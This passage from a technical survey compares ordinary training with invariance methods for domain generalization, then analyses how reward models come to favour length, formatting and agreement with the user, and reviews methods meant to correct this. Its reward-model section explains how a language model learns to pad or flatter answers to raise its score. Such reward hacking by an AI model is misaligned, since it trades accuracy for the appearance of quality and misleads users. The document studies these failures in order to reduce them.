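In *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) examined income, public health coverage and voting, three of the tasks with the largest gaps between causal and full models. Many of the supposedly causal features were among those whose relation to the target changed most between environments, while many of the other features' relations to it barely changed. Machlanski and colleagues conclude that the causal labels were wrong or that hidden variables affected both the features and the target, so the stability the theory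 assumes was missing.

This defends the theory better than the practice. Nastl and Hardt accept the theory and question only how often its assumptions hold. If consulting the research literature and experts yields a list of unstable "causes", a practitioner who does the same will probably get a similar list. Checking each feature's stability across the training environments would help, but the analyst would then be choosing features because they are stable rather than because they are causes.

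The other main objection is that the shifts may be too mild. The theorem behind causal prediction guarantees that the causal model has the lowest worst-case error when the data include every direct cause and interventions on the features can be arbitrarily large, but the model may not have the lowest error in a particular hospital or state that differs only a little from the others. In Nastl and Hardt's own simulations, causal features did best only after a strong shift.

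A simulation by Machlanski and colleagues shows how strong the shift must be. The target is

y = ax + s(b·r) + noise,

where x is the feature labelled causal, r stands for several features labelled non-causal, and s is 1 in training. When s stayed at 1, a regression on all the features did better. When s became −1, the regression on x alone did better. If x and r are independent with mean zero, the point at which the ranking changes is easy to find. Let B be the variance that r contributes to y in training. Keeping the trained weights on r adds (1 − s)²B to the squared error in the new environment, whereas dropping r adds s²B. Dropping r is therefore better only if s falls below 0.5, which means that the relation has lost more than half its strength.

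In this equation, r directly affects y, so it acts as a cause whose effect changes, despite its label. The simulation provides evidence about stable and unstable features, regardless of which ones are causes.

Nastl and Hardt offer a possible reason why predictors that use all features do so well. They observe that if the environments are positive reweightings of one another, the best classifier in one is also the best in the others. This is true if the weights depend only on the inputs, as when a clinic sees more elderly patients but the risk for a given patient is unchanged. It can fail if the weights also depend on the label, as they do in the two-bit model, where the best classifier follows colour in one environment and predicts the opposite in another.

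### When a benchmark can reveal a benefit

In many benchmarks, models that are more accurate in the training environments are also more accurate in the test environments, a pattern called "accuracy on the line". Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that this pattern arises because the benchmarks lack the shifts they are supposed to test. They argue that a valid benchmark must include a change in a spurious correlation that harms models relying on it. Many popular benchmarks include no such change, so ERM's high scores on them are not evidence that it is robust to one.

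The two-bit model makes this criterion exact. Suppose a model classifies a random share of images by colour and the rest by digit. Its accuracy in per cent, with the colour's disagreement rate β at 0.1 and 0.2 in training, is:

| Share classified by colour | Training | Test at β = 0.2 | Test at β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| Half | 80 | 77.5 | 42.5 |
| All | 85 | 80 | 10 |

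At β = 0.2, training and test accuracy rise together, and relying on colour improves the benchmark score. Ignoring colour gives higher test accuracy only when β exceeds 0.25, the digit's error rate. A test with a smaller β can include a real shift in the nuisance but cannot show a benefit from ignoring it.

Averaging over test environments can also hide a failure. DomainBed holds out each of the three coloured-digit environments in turn, so training includes the β = 0.9 environment in two of the three cases. Under the two-bit model, ERM follows the digit in those two cases and reaches 75% accuracy. It gets 10% when the β = 0.9 environment is held out, for an average of 53%, close to the 51.5% that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz measured.

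*Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) reports that adding a training environment in which colour matched the label 70% of the time left a wide gap between the worst and the median test environment. Adding one in which colour mostly disagreed with the label made the gap much smaller. The two-bit model also predicts this. With the first addition, the average disagreement between colour and label in training is 20%, so ERM still relies on colour. With the second, it is about 37%, so ERM relies on the digit.

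Even a benchmark with accuracy on the line may contain examples on which more accurate models do worse. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, developed OODSelect to search for such examples. In widely used benchmarks, they found subsets, sometimes more than half of the test set, on which higher accuracy in training environments predicted lower accuracy at test. Overall test accuracy can still rise if the gains on other examples are large enough. For example, if each extra point of training accuracy lowers accuracy by one point on 60% of the test examples and raises it by four points on the rest, overall test accuracy rises by one point.

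A method that searches for such examples will tend to find some by chance, so their existence alone is weak evidence. The size of the subsets and the report that the examples in them share a recognisable meaning are stronger evidence. If a subset corresponds to a group of patients or a type of scene, an average gain is of little use to someone whose cases mostly belong to that subset.

The critique weakens the evidence against invariant training but doesn't provide evidence for it. Benchmarks chosen because spurious correlations reverse in them can show whether a method copes with reversal, but not how often users will encounter a reversal. Nastl and Hardt put the burden of proof on supporters of causal methods to provide real datasets where these methods succeed. They mention some candidates, including predicting hospital deaths after a change in the clinical record system.

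### A known source in clinical text

Tan and colleagues, whose DeconDTN-Toolkit extends DomainBed to text, tested models on data where the nuisance is the source of the text and its relation to the label reverses between training and test. They used clinical notes from different sources to detect drug abuse and predict death, and posts from two collections to detect hate speech. In training, about 20% of examples from one source and 80% from the other were positive. At test, they reversed these rates but kept the overall shares of labels and sources the same. A model that learned only to recognise the source would therefore fall from 80% to 20% accuracy.

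Each method had 16 tuning trials, and the chosen settings were repeated with five random seeds. The table gives the lowest test accuracy in any group of examples, in per cent.

| Training method | Drug abuse | Death | Hate speech | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 83 | 37 | 51 | 57 |
| IRM | 85 | 40 | 51 | 59 |
| ERM after repeating examples | 87 | 47 | 58 | 64 |
| ERM after discarding examples | 87 | 47 | 61 | 65 |

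IRM's gains over ERM were no larger than the usual variation between seeds. Balancing the labels within each source helped more than IRM did. With 1,000 notes from each source, for example, balancing would keep 200 positive and 200 negative notes from each. This discards 60% of the data, but the source no longer predicts the label, so using it doesn't help ERM fit the labels. Tan and colleagues found the same advantage for balancing when the nuisance was sex, race or genre.

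Balancing did not solve death prediction, where every method stayed below 50% in the worst group. It also requires a recorded nuisance variable and enough examples of each combination of nuisance and label. If a rare condition appeared at only one hospital, balancing would leave almost no examples to train on. The experimenters created the shift by sampling, with two sources and two labels, so the size of the gain may not carry over to a natural change between hospitals.

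ERM did not reach satisfactory accuracy on the reversed data at any point in training, so stopping at a different time would not have fixed the failure. Accuracy on the original mix did not predict it. Tan and colleagues predicted it better by testing each model on a series of mixtures, from strongly favouring one source to strongly favouring the other. Worst-group accuracy changed almost linearly with the logarithm of the ratio between the sources' positive rates, and this relationship explained 86% to 97% of the variation in the three tasks. A hospital that knows its sources can run this test before using a model.

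### When to prefer ordinary training

ERM is the better choice when the nuisance will probably remain useful. In the two-bit model, it has a lower loss than the digit-only predictor until colour disagrees with the label about 30% of the time. In the regression example, the unstable features are worth keeping until they lose half their strength. An analyst can compare such a threshold with the variation between past sites or years and choose ERM if the largest plausible change is well below it.

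ERM is also preferable when only the mix of inputs will change, the training data cover the inputs expected in use, and the model is flexible enough to learn the relation between inputs and label. The tabular tasks may often meet these conditions. Restricting the model to a short list of causes then discards information and adds little protection.

If a reversal is likely but the nuisance is recorded, balancing the training data and then using ERM is a sensible first attempt. ERM is also a sensible first attempt if the analyst can edit the nuisance in the training data or add labelled examples from an environment where its relation to the target is different. These options change ERM's training data, so they avoid the unstable optimisation that makes IRM hard to tune.

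An invariance penalty is worth trying when a harmful shift is plausible, nobody can balance or edit the nuisance out of the data, and the available environments differ enough to expose it. The analyst also needs a validation environment where relying on the nuisance gives worse results than relying on the signal. Without one, the extra tuning is likely to produce a model close to ERM.

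## Training language models and reward models to ignore style

Developers often finish training a language model by using a second network, the reward model, to score its responses. If the reward model scores long or flattering answers too highly, the language model learns to write them. Length, formatting and agreement with the user are therefore common nuisance variables, although each can also indicate quality.

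### How a preference for length arises

A reward model learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt x. A person or another AI model marks one response, y_w, as better than the other, y_l. The usual Bradley–Terry model turns the two scores into a probability:

P(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), with σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

Training minimises the average of −log P, which is ERM with pairs as examples. The loss depends only on differences between scores for the same prompt, so adding a constant to every score for one prompt doesn't change it.

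The language model π then learns to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where π_ref is the model before this step, KL measures how far π has moved from it, and β sets the price of moving.

Annotators may like long or flattering answers. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) draws this as an arrow from the nuisance to the preference label. But a reward model can learn to score longer answers higher even if annotators care only about accuracy.

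Suppose annotators compare 100 pairs of answers and always choose the more accurate one. In every pair, one answer is 100 words longer, and the longer answer is more accurate in 70 pairs. The reward model's estimate of which answer is more accurate is correct in only 80% of pairs, whichever answer is longer.

| Which answer looks more accurate | Pairs | Annotators chose the longer | Annotators chose the shorter |
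|---|---|---|---|
| The longer | 62 | 56 | 6 |
| The shorter | 38 | 14 | 24 |

Suppose the reward model's score gives *a* points for looking more accurate and *b* points per 100 words. The best fit has *a* + *b* = ln(56/6) = 2.23 and *a* − *b* = ln(24/14) = 0.54, so *a* = 1.39 and *b* = 0.85. The reward model gives points for length for the same reason that ERM used colour in the two-bit model.

The preference for length does no harm on these pairs, because a exceeds b and the answer that looks more accurate always scores higher. But an answer that looks less accurate would score higher if it were more than 164 words longer, and the language model can write such answers.

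The policy that maximises the objective above multiplies the reference probability of each response by exp(r/β) and rescales. Suppose the original lengths follow a normal distribution with a mean of 200 words and a standard deviation of 50, and are unrelated to how accurate the answers look. With β = 0.1, the mean length rises by 0.85 × 0.5² / 0.1 ≈ 2.12 hundred words, to about 412 words. The extra length adds 1.8 to the average score, more than the 1.39 for looking accurate, even though it need not make any answer more accurate.

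### Crome: edited pairs and ties

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, propose a method called Crome, which adds synthetic pairs to the training data:

1. **List the attributes.** A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, names five attributes that should determine quality, such as factuality and relevance.
2. **Edit one attribute at a time.** The same model improves a rejected answer or worsens a chosen one in a single attribute, changing as little else as possible. The better version gets the preference label.
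3. **Make ties.** Two answers, original or edited, go with an unrelated question. Neither answers it, so the label is a tie.
4. **Filter.** An ordinary reward model predicts the preference in each synthetic pair. Only pairs where its prediction differs from the label by more than 0.2 stay in, with a tie counting as 0.5.
5. **Train on everything.** The final set is about 3.5 times as large as the original 60,000 pairs.

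If Δ is the difference between the two scores, the loss is

−log σ(Δ) for a preference, and −½[log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)] for a tie.

The tie loss is smallest at Δ = 0. (The published formula subtracts this term, which would push tied scores apart, but the accompanying text makes the intention clear.)

The edited pairs directly enforce sensitivity to the signal, while the ties are meant to enforce insensitivity to nuisance variables without requiring a list of them. For example, if two answers to a question about photosynthesis are both about mortgages, training penalizes the model for scoring the one with bullet points higher.

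However, a model can satisfy every such tie and still favour bullet points in relevant answers. For example, a score of relevance × (accuracy + length) is zero for both answers in every tie, because their relevance to the unrelated question is zero, but it still rewards length in relevant answers. The ties help only if the network generalises from irrelevant answers to relevant ones.

Srivastava and colleagues also tried ties that keep the original question. One kind pairs an answer with its paraphrase. Another pairs the chosen answer with a version of the rejected answer, rewritten to match the chosen answer's content but keep its own style. Every kind of tie improved on training with edited pairs alone. Ties with unrelated questions did best on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model picks the better answer in chat, safety and reasoning. The content-matched rewrites did best on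 reWordBench, which alters the RewardBench examples in ways meant to preserve their meaning, such as paraphrases, typing errors and irrelevant code. The reWordBench result fits the argument above, since only ties that keep the question directly teach a model to ignore style in relevant answers.

The table shows accuracy in per cent for the main version of Crome, built on the language model Gemma-2-9B-IT. RRM is an earlier method that adds pairs containing answers to other questions. UltraFeedback is the source of the original pairs.

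| Reward model | UltraFeedback | RewardBench | reWordBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads both answers together: standard | 74.6 | 81.2 | 60.0 |
| Reads both answers together: RRM | 75.2 | 82.5 | 64.7 |
| Reads both answers together: Crome | 74.0 | 87.8 | 72.7 |
| Scores each answer separately: standard | 74.6 | 79.1 | 61.5 |
| Scores each answer separately: RRM | 74.8 | 83.5 | 65.7 |
| Scores each answer separately: Crome | 74.0 | 85.5 | 69.8 |

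Crome loses about half a point on the original kind of data but gains much more on the other two tests. In the version that reads both answers together, its lead over RRM comes mainly from safety (12.4 points) and reasoning (7.1 points). The version that scores answers separately trails RRM by 3.3 points on the harder chat comparisons.

Crome's lead over RRM fell from 5.3 to 2.6 points on RewardBench and from 8.0 to 3.2 on reWordBench when the open model Gemma-3-27B-IT replaced Gemini as the editing model. Srivastava and colleagues suggest that Crome's strength comes from its causal method rather than the editing model's knowledge, but drops this large suggest that both contribute.

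They also tested the reward models under optimisation, by having each one pick from N answers that a language model wrote to each prompt. As N grew from 2 to 32, the share of harmful prompts that drew a harmful answer rose from 32.8% to 42.1% with the standard reward model, from 32.5% to 41.7% with RRM, and by less with Crome, from 32.2% to 39.4%. On general prompts with N = 32, GPT-4 preferred Crome's choice in 44.8% of cases and the standard model's in 21.9%.

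### When style depends on quality

Crome assumes that the true reward depends only on the question and the causal attributes. This relation should hold across annotators and writers, while correlations between style and quality may change.

Srivastava and colleagues also prove that, under stronger assumptions, the error in the estimated reward grows only logarithmically with the number of style attributes. They assume that every attribute is either present or absent, that each edit changes exactly one causal attribute, and that no causal attribute affects a style attribute.

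The assumption about style fails for many ordinary edits. For example, adding a missing step to a proof also makes it longer. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge this outside the theorem, noting that length can change with clarity, and they offer the ties as a remedy.

For example, suppose every edit adds one missing step and 50 words. If the score gives a points per step and b points per 100 words, the edited pairs determine only a + 0.5b. The values a = 2, b = 0 fit as well as a = 1, b = 2, but with the second set, 100 words of padding raise the score as much as a real step with its 50 words. Edits that lower quality while adding words, such as inserting a false sentence, would distinguish the two.

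The example also shows why length is an awkward nuisance variable. If completeness is part of quality, better answers will be longer on average. A good reward model should not reward padding, but its scores may still rise with length.

### Matching scores across lengths

Wang and colleagues ask the user to name the nuisance, such as length. They sort the responses into bins by length and minimise

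L_pref + λ Σ MMD(P_m(r), P_m′(r)), summed over pairs of bins m and m′.

L_pref is the ordinary preference loss, P_m(r) is the distribution of scores in bin m, and MMD (maximum mean discrepancy) measures how far apart two distributions are. The penalty directly enforces a necessary condition for counterfactual invariance, but only L_pref keeps the scores sensitive to the causal signal.

The unconditional version of the penalty compares all responses, while the conditional version compares chosen responses only with other chosen ones and rejected responses only with other rejected ones. In the invented pairs, a perfect judge of accuracy gives 1 to the better answer and 0 to the worse one, so longer answers average 0.7 and shorter ones 0.3. The unconditional version penalizes the judge for this difference, but the conditional version doesn't, because every chosen answer scores 1 and every rejected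 answer scores 0, whatever its length.

If annotators favour long answers, the conditional version can be the wrong one. A short answer then has to be especially good to be chosen, so chosen short answers should get higher scores than chosen long ones.

Wang and colleagues tested both versions on Llama-3 8B. In one experiment, the model classified reviews as positive or negative after training on data in which every positive review was linked to one concept, such as food. The table averages their results over three concepts per dataset. Accuracy is measured on reviews that mention the concept. Bias measures how strongly the concept shifts the model's answer in either direction, so zero is best.

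| Dataset | Standard: accuracy / bias | Unconditional: accuracy / bias | Conditional: accuracy / bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 70.1% / 13.9 | 97.7% / 3.8 | 98.6% / 0.6 |
| IMDB | 73.9% / 18.2 | 88.0% / 11.7 | 57.6% / 6.2 |
| Amazon shoes | 67.0% / 9.9 | 65.3% / 2.3 | 82.4% / 1.8 |

Someone who looked only at bias would choose the conditional version for IMDB, even though its accuracy there is not far above the 50% of random guessing. A two-sided test is meant to detect this kind of loss in accuracy.

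In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues put the phrase "Yes, you are right." at the start of the chosen response with 80% probability and of the rejected one with 20%. After reinforcement learning, they sampled 50 answers to each test prompt. All 50 contained the phrase for 92.7% of prompts with the standard reward model, 62.6% with the unconditional version and 19.8% with the conditional one.

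But in the paper's prompt template, the user always suggests the correct answer, so the phrase treated as a nuisance is accurate feedback. The experiment shows that the penalty can stop the model from habitually using the phrase, but not that the model would correct a mistaken user.

For length, Wang and colleagues report that both versions won more comparisons than a standard reward model with a simple length penalty. Reward models with a stronger matching penalty also ranked shorter answers higher. Wang and colleagues interpret this as reduced length bias, but a model that had begun to prefer brevity for its own sake would produce the same trend.

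### Splitting the representation

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, propose CausalRM, which does not require anyone to name the nuisance. It splits the network's representation into a causal part z_c and a non-causal part z_n. The reward depends only on z_c. A decoder has to reconstruct the original representation from both parts, and an adversary tries to predict preferences from z_n. Training solves

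min over the network, max over the adversary, of L_pref + λ₁K_c + λ₂L_rec + λ₃K_n − λ₄L_adv.

K_c and K_n limit how much information each part holds, L_rec is the reconstruction error, and L_adv is the adversary's loss. Training adjusts the adversary to reduce L_adv and the rest of the network to increase it.

This objective does not distinguish accuracy from length. In the invented pairs, length alone predicts 70% of the choices. If z_n contained length, the adversary would use it, so training would push length out of z_n. The decoder still needs length, so it can only go into z_c. Only the limit on information in z_c works against this, and that limit applies to signal as well as nuisance. The objective therefore enforces sensitivity to whatever predicts preferences directly, but insensitivity to nuisance only indirectly. Lin and colleagues' impossibility result for pooled data gives reason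 to expect this gap.

CausalRM still did well in practice. The next table gives results in mathematics, with Qwen2.5-Math-7B as the base model. InfoRM limits information without splitting the representation, and GoalRM uses contrastive learning to separate good responses from bad ones. Each cell gives the average, in per cent, on familiar test sets and then on new ones.

| Reward model | Picks the preferred solution | Correct answers by the language model trained on it |
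|---|---|---|
| None | – | 66.9 / 80.0 |
| Standard | 67.9 / 83.0 | 67.8 / 83.1 |
| InfoRM | 66.1 / 82.5 | 48.0 / 49.9 |
| GoalRM | 68.3 / 82.2 | 72.5 / 88.5 |
| CausalRM | 70.1 / 85.6 | 74.0 / 89.6 |

InfoRM picked the preferred solution almost as often as the standard reward model, but the language model trained on it got far fewer answers right. During training, the predicted reward and the language model's accuracy diverged sharply. Accuracy on fixed pairs is evidently a poor guide to whether a reward model remains reliable when a language model optimises against it.

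Yang and colleagues also trained reward models on dialogues in which 80% of chosen responses and 20% of rejected ones began with "Sure, here is the response:". When only one response in a pair had the phrase, it was the chosen one about 94% of the time. In testing, they added the phrase to chosen and rejected responses equally often. Accuracy on familiar dialogue sets was lower than after training on clean data, by 11.4 points for the standard model, 4.0 for InfoRM and 1.7 for CausalRM. Since InfoRM also lost fairly little accuracy, limiting the information a model keeps about its input may account for much of CausalRM's benefit.

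The CausalRM experiments measured length bias by grouping preferred mathematical solutions by length and averaging the scores in each group. CausalRM's averages hardly varied, while the other models gave lower scores to longer solutions. However, the groups contain solutions to different problems. Bradley–Terry scores have an arbitrary constant for each prompt, so harder problems with longer solutions could have lower scores even if the model had no preference for brevity. Comparing long and short solutions to the same problem would be a better test.

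Crome, distribution matching and CausalRM were tested by their own developers on different data, so these numbers don't show which is best.

### IRM on text with planted shortcuts

Unlike these three methods, *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* compares training environments. It applies IRM itself to text, with environments designed to expose the nuisance. DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model that is kept fixed, turns each text into 768 numbers, and ERM or IRMv1 trains a single linear layer on those numbers. The tasks are to predict whether readers found a book review helpful, what topic a news article covers, and whether a film description belongs to a thriller or a romance.

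The experimenters linked a nuisance to the label in three ways:

- **Label-generated:** the label determines which token they insert before common words such as "the".
- **Confounding:** a hidden variable affects both the label and the inserted token.
- **Selection:** they sample texts in which some feature tends to match the label. For the film descriptions, this feature is length.

With label-generated and selected nuisances, the nuisance matched the label in 70% of examples in one training environment, 90% in the other and none at test. With confounding, the token misreported the hidden variable 1% and 10% of the time in training and always at test. Test accuracy in per cent was:

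| Nuisance | Book reviews: ERM / IRM | News: ERM / IRM | Films: ERM / IRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-generated | 11.7 / 67.2 | 41.7 / 79.8 | 14.7 / 72.8 |
| Confounding | 50.1 / 63.8 | 24.4 / 69.9 | 62.2 / 69.1 |
| Selection | 54.4 / 72.1 | 75.6 / 83.6 | 20.9 / 70.1 |

IRM lost between 2.2 and 11.7 points on data resembling the training set. The bottom right cell shows that IRM can overcome a length shortcut when the shortcut's strength differs between environments.

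The experimenters chose the penalty weight by test-environment accuracy, which favours IRM. The text describes IRM as consistently better, but their search raises doubts about the results for confounding, where ERM beat every IRM setting in all 12 combinations of dataset and label noise. For the other two kinds of nuisance, IRM with the chosen weight beat ERM in 23 of 24 comparisons.

Two further tests used more natural nuisances. In one, models had to distinguish between two professions, such as physician and nurse, from short biographies. The person's gender matched the one typical of the profession in 99% of examples in one training set and 80% in the other, and the experimenters reversed this correlation in the test data. Over ten pairs of professions, IRM raised average accuracy from 43.4% to 78.8%. For attorneys and paralegals, accuracy rose from 8.4% to 47.1%, still below random guessing.

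The other test inserted actors' names into 5% of film reviews, with Morgan Freeman marking mostly positive reviews and Adam Sandler mostly negative ones. With a penalty weight of 100, the results were:

| Test reviews | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 75.9% | 71.6% |
| Name agrees with the label | 87.0% | 72.6% |
| Name contradicts the label | 57.4% | 67.1% |

IRM relied much less on the names but lost 4.3 points on unedited reviews, so the penalty probably also removed some useful information. With a penalty weight of 10, overall test accuracy was 74.5%, against 73.9% for ERM, but the model remained much more sensitive to misleading names.

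ERM was the only baseline. The experimenters knew each nuisance, so they could have balanced the training data instead. Balancing worked better than IRM on Tan and colleagues' clinical notes. In Dranker and colleagues' study of natural language inference, IRM helped more when the researchers built the environments around a known bias.

### Gradient alignment in distillation

In distillation, a smaller student model learns from a larger teacher model's worked solutions. The student may associate a type of reasoning with the vocabulary of one field and fail when the same logic appears in another field. *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation* therefore treats mathematics, medicine, law and science as four environments. GPT-4.5 extracts the logical structure of a problem and writes a version of the problem, with a solution, for each field. The student is LLaMA-2-7B.

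The method, IGA, changes the training step rather than adding a penalty to the loss. For each weight, it computes the gradient in every field, then the mean g and variance V of the four gradients. The step uses

g × exp(−τV), with τ = 0.5.

If the four gradients are all 1, the full 1 passes through. If they are 3, −1, 3 and −1, the mean is still 1 but the variance is 4, so only 0.14 passes. The right τ depends on the scale of the gradients, because if all of them were 100 times smaller, the same disagreement would have almost no effect with the same τ.

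IGA averaged 77.0% accuracy on unfamiliar problems from four reasoning benchmarks, compared with 71.2% for the best of the eight baselines, 67.3% for V-REx, 66.7% for IRM and 63.8% for ERM. The rewritten problems explain much of the gain. On three of the benchmarks, training on a single field scored 12.6 points lower than the full method, while training on all four fields with plain gradient averaging scored 4.1 points lower. About two thirds of the improvement over single-field training therefore came from the data. Plain averaging also beat all eight baselines on these three benchmarks. The paper attributes part of IGA's lead to its data, so the comparison with IRM doesn't isolate the effect of the training method.

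The rewritten problems also make it easy to contaminate a test set. When versions of the same problem appeared in both the training and test sets, accuracy rose by about 10 points because the student had already been trained on the same logic in another field. Avoiding this requires keeping all versions of a problem in the same set.

The paper measures invariance by how much the student's internal representation varies between versions of a problem. The value was 0.031 for IGA and 0.089 for the next best method, a factor of 2.9 rather than the fourfold improvement the paper claims. The measure tests only for invariance, so a representation that is identical for every problem would get a perfect score of zero. Halving all the internal values would also divide the score by four without changing what the representation contains.

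Some of the reported numbers are surprisingly regular. Removing one component lowers accuracy by exactly 3.2 points on each of three benchmarks, and two other changes lower it by 2.1 and 5.8 points on all three, although repeated runs of the full method differ by about half a point. The paper also gives a representation score for GPT-4.5, whose internal values OpenAI does not make public. These results need independent replication before anyone relies on them.
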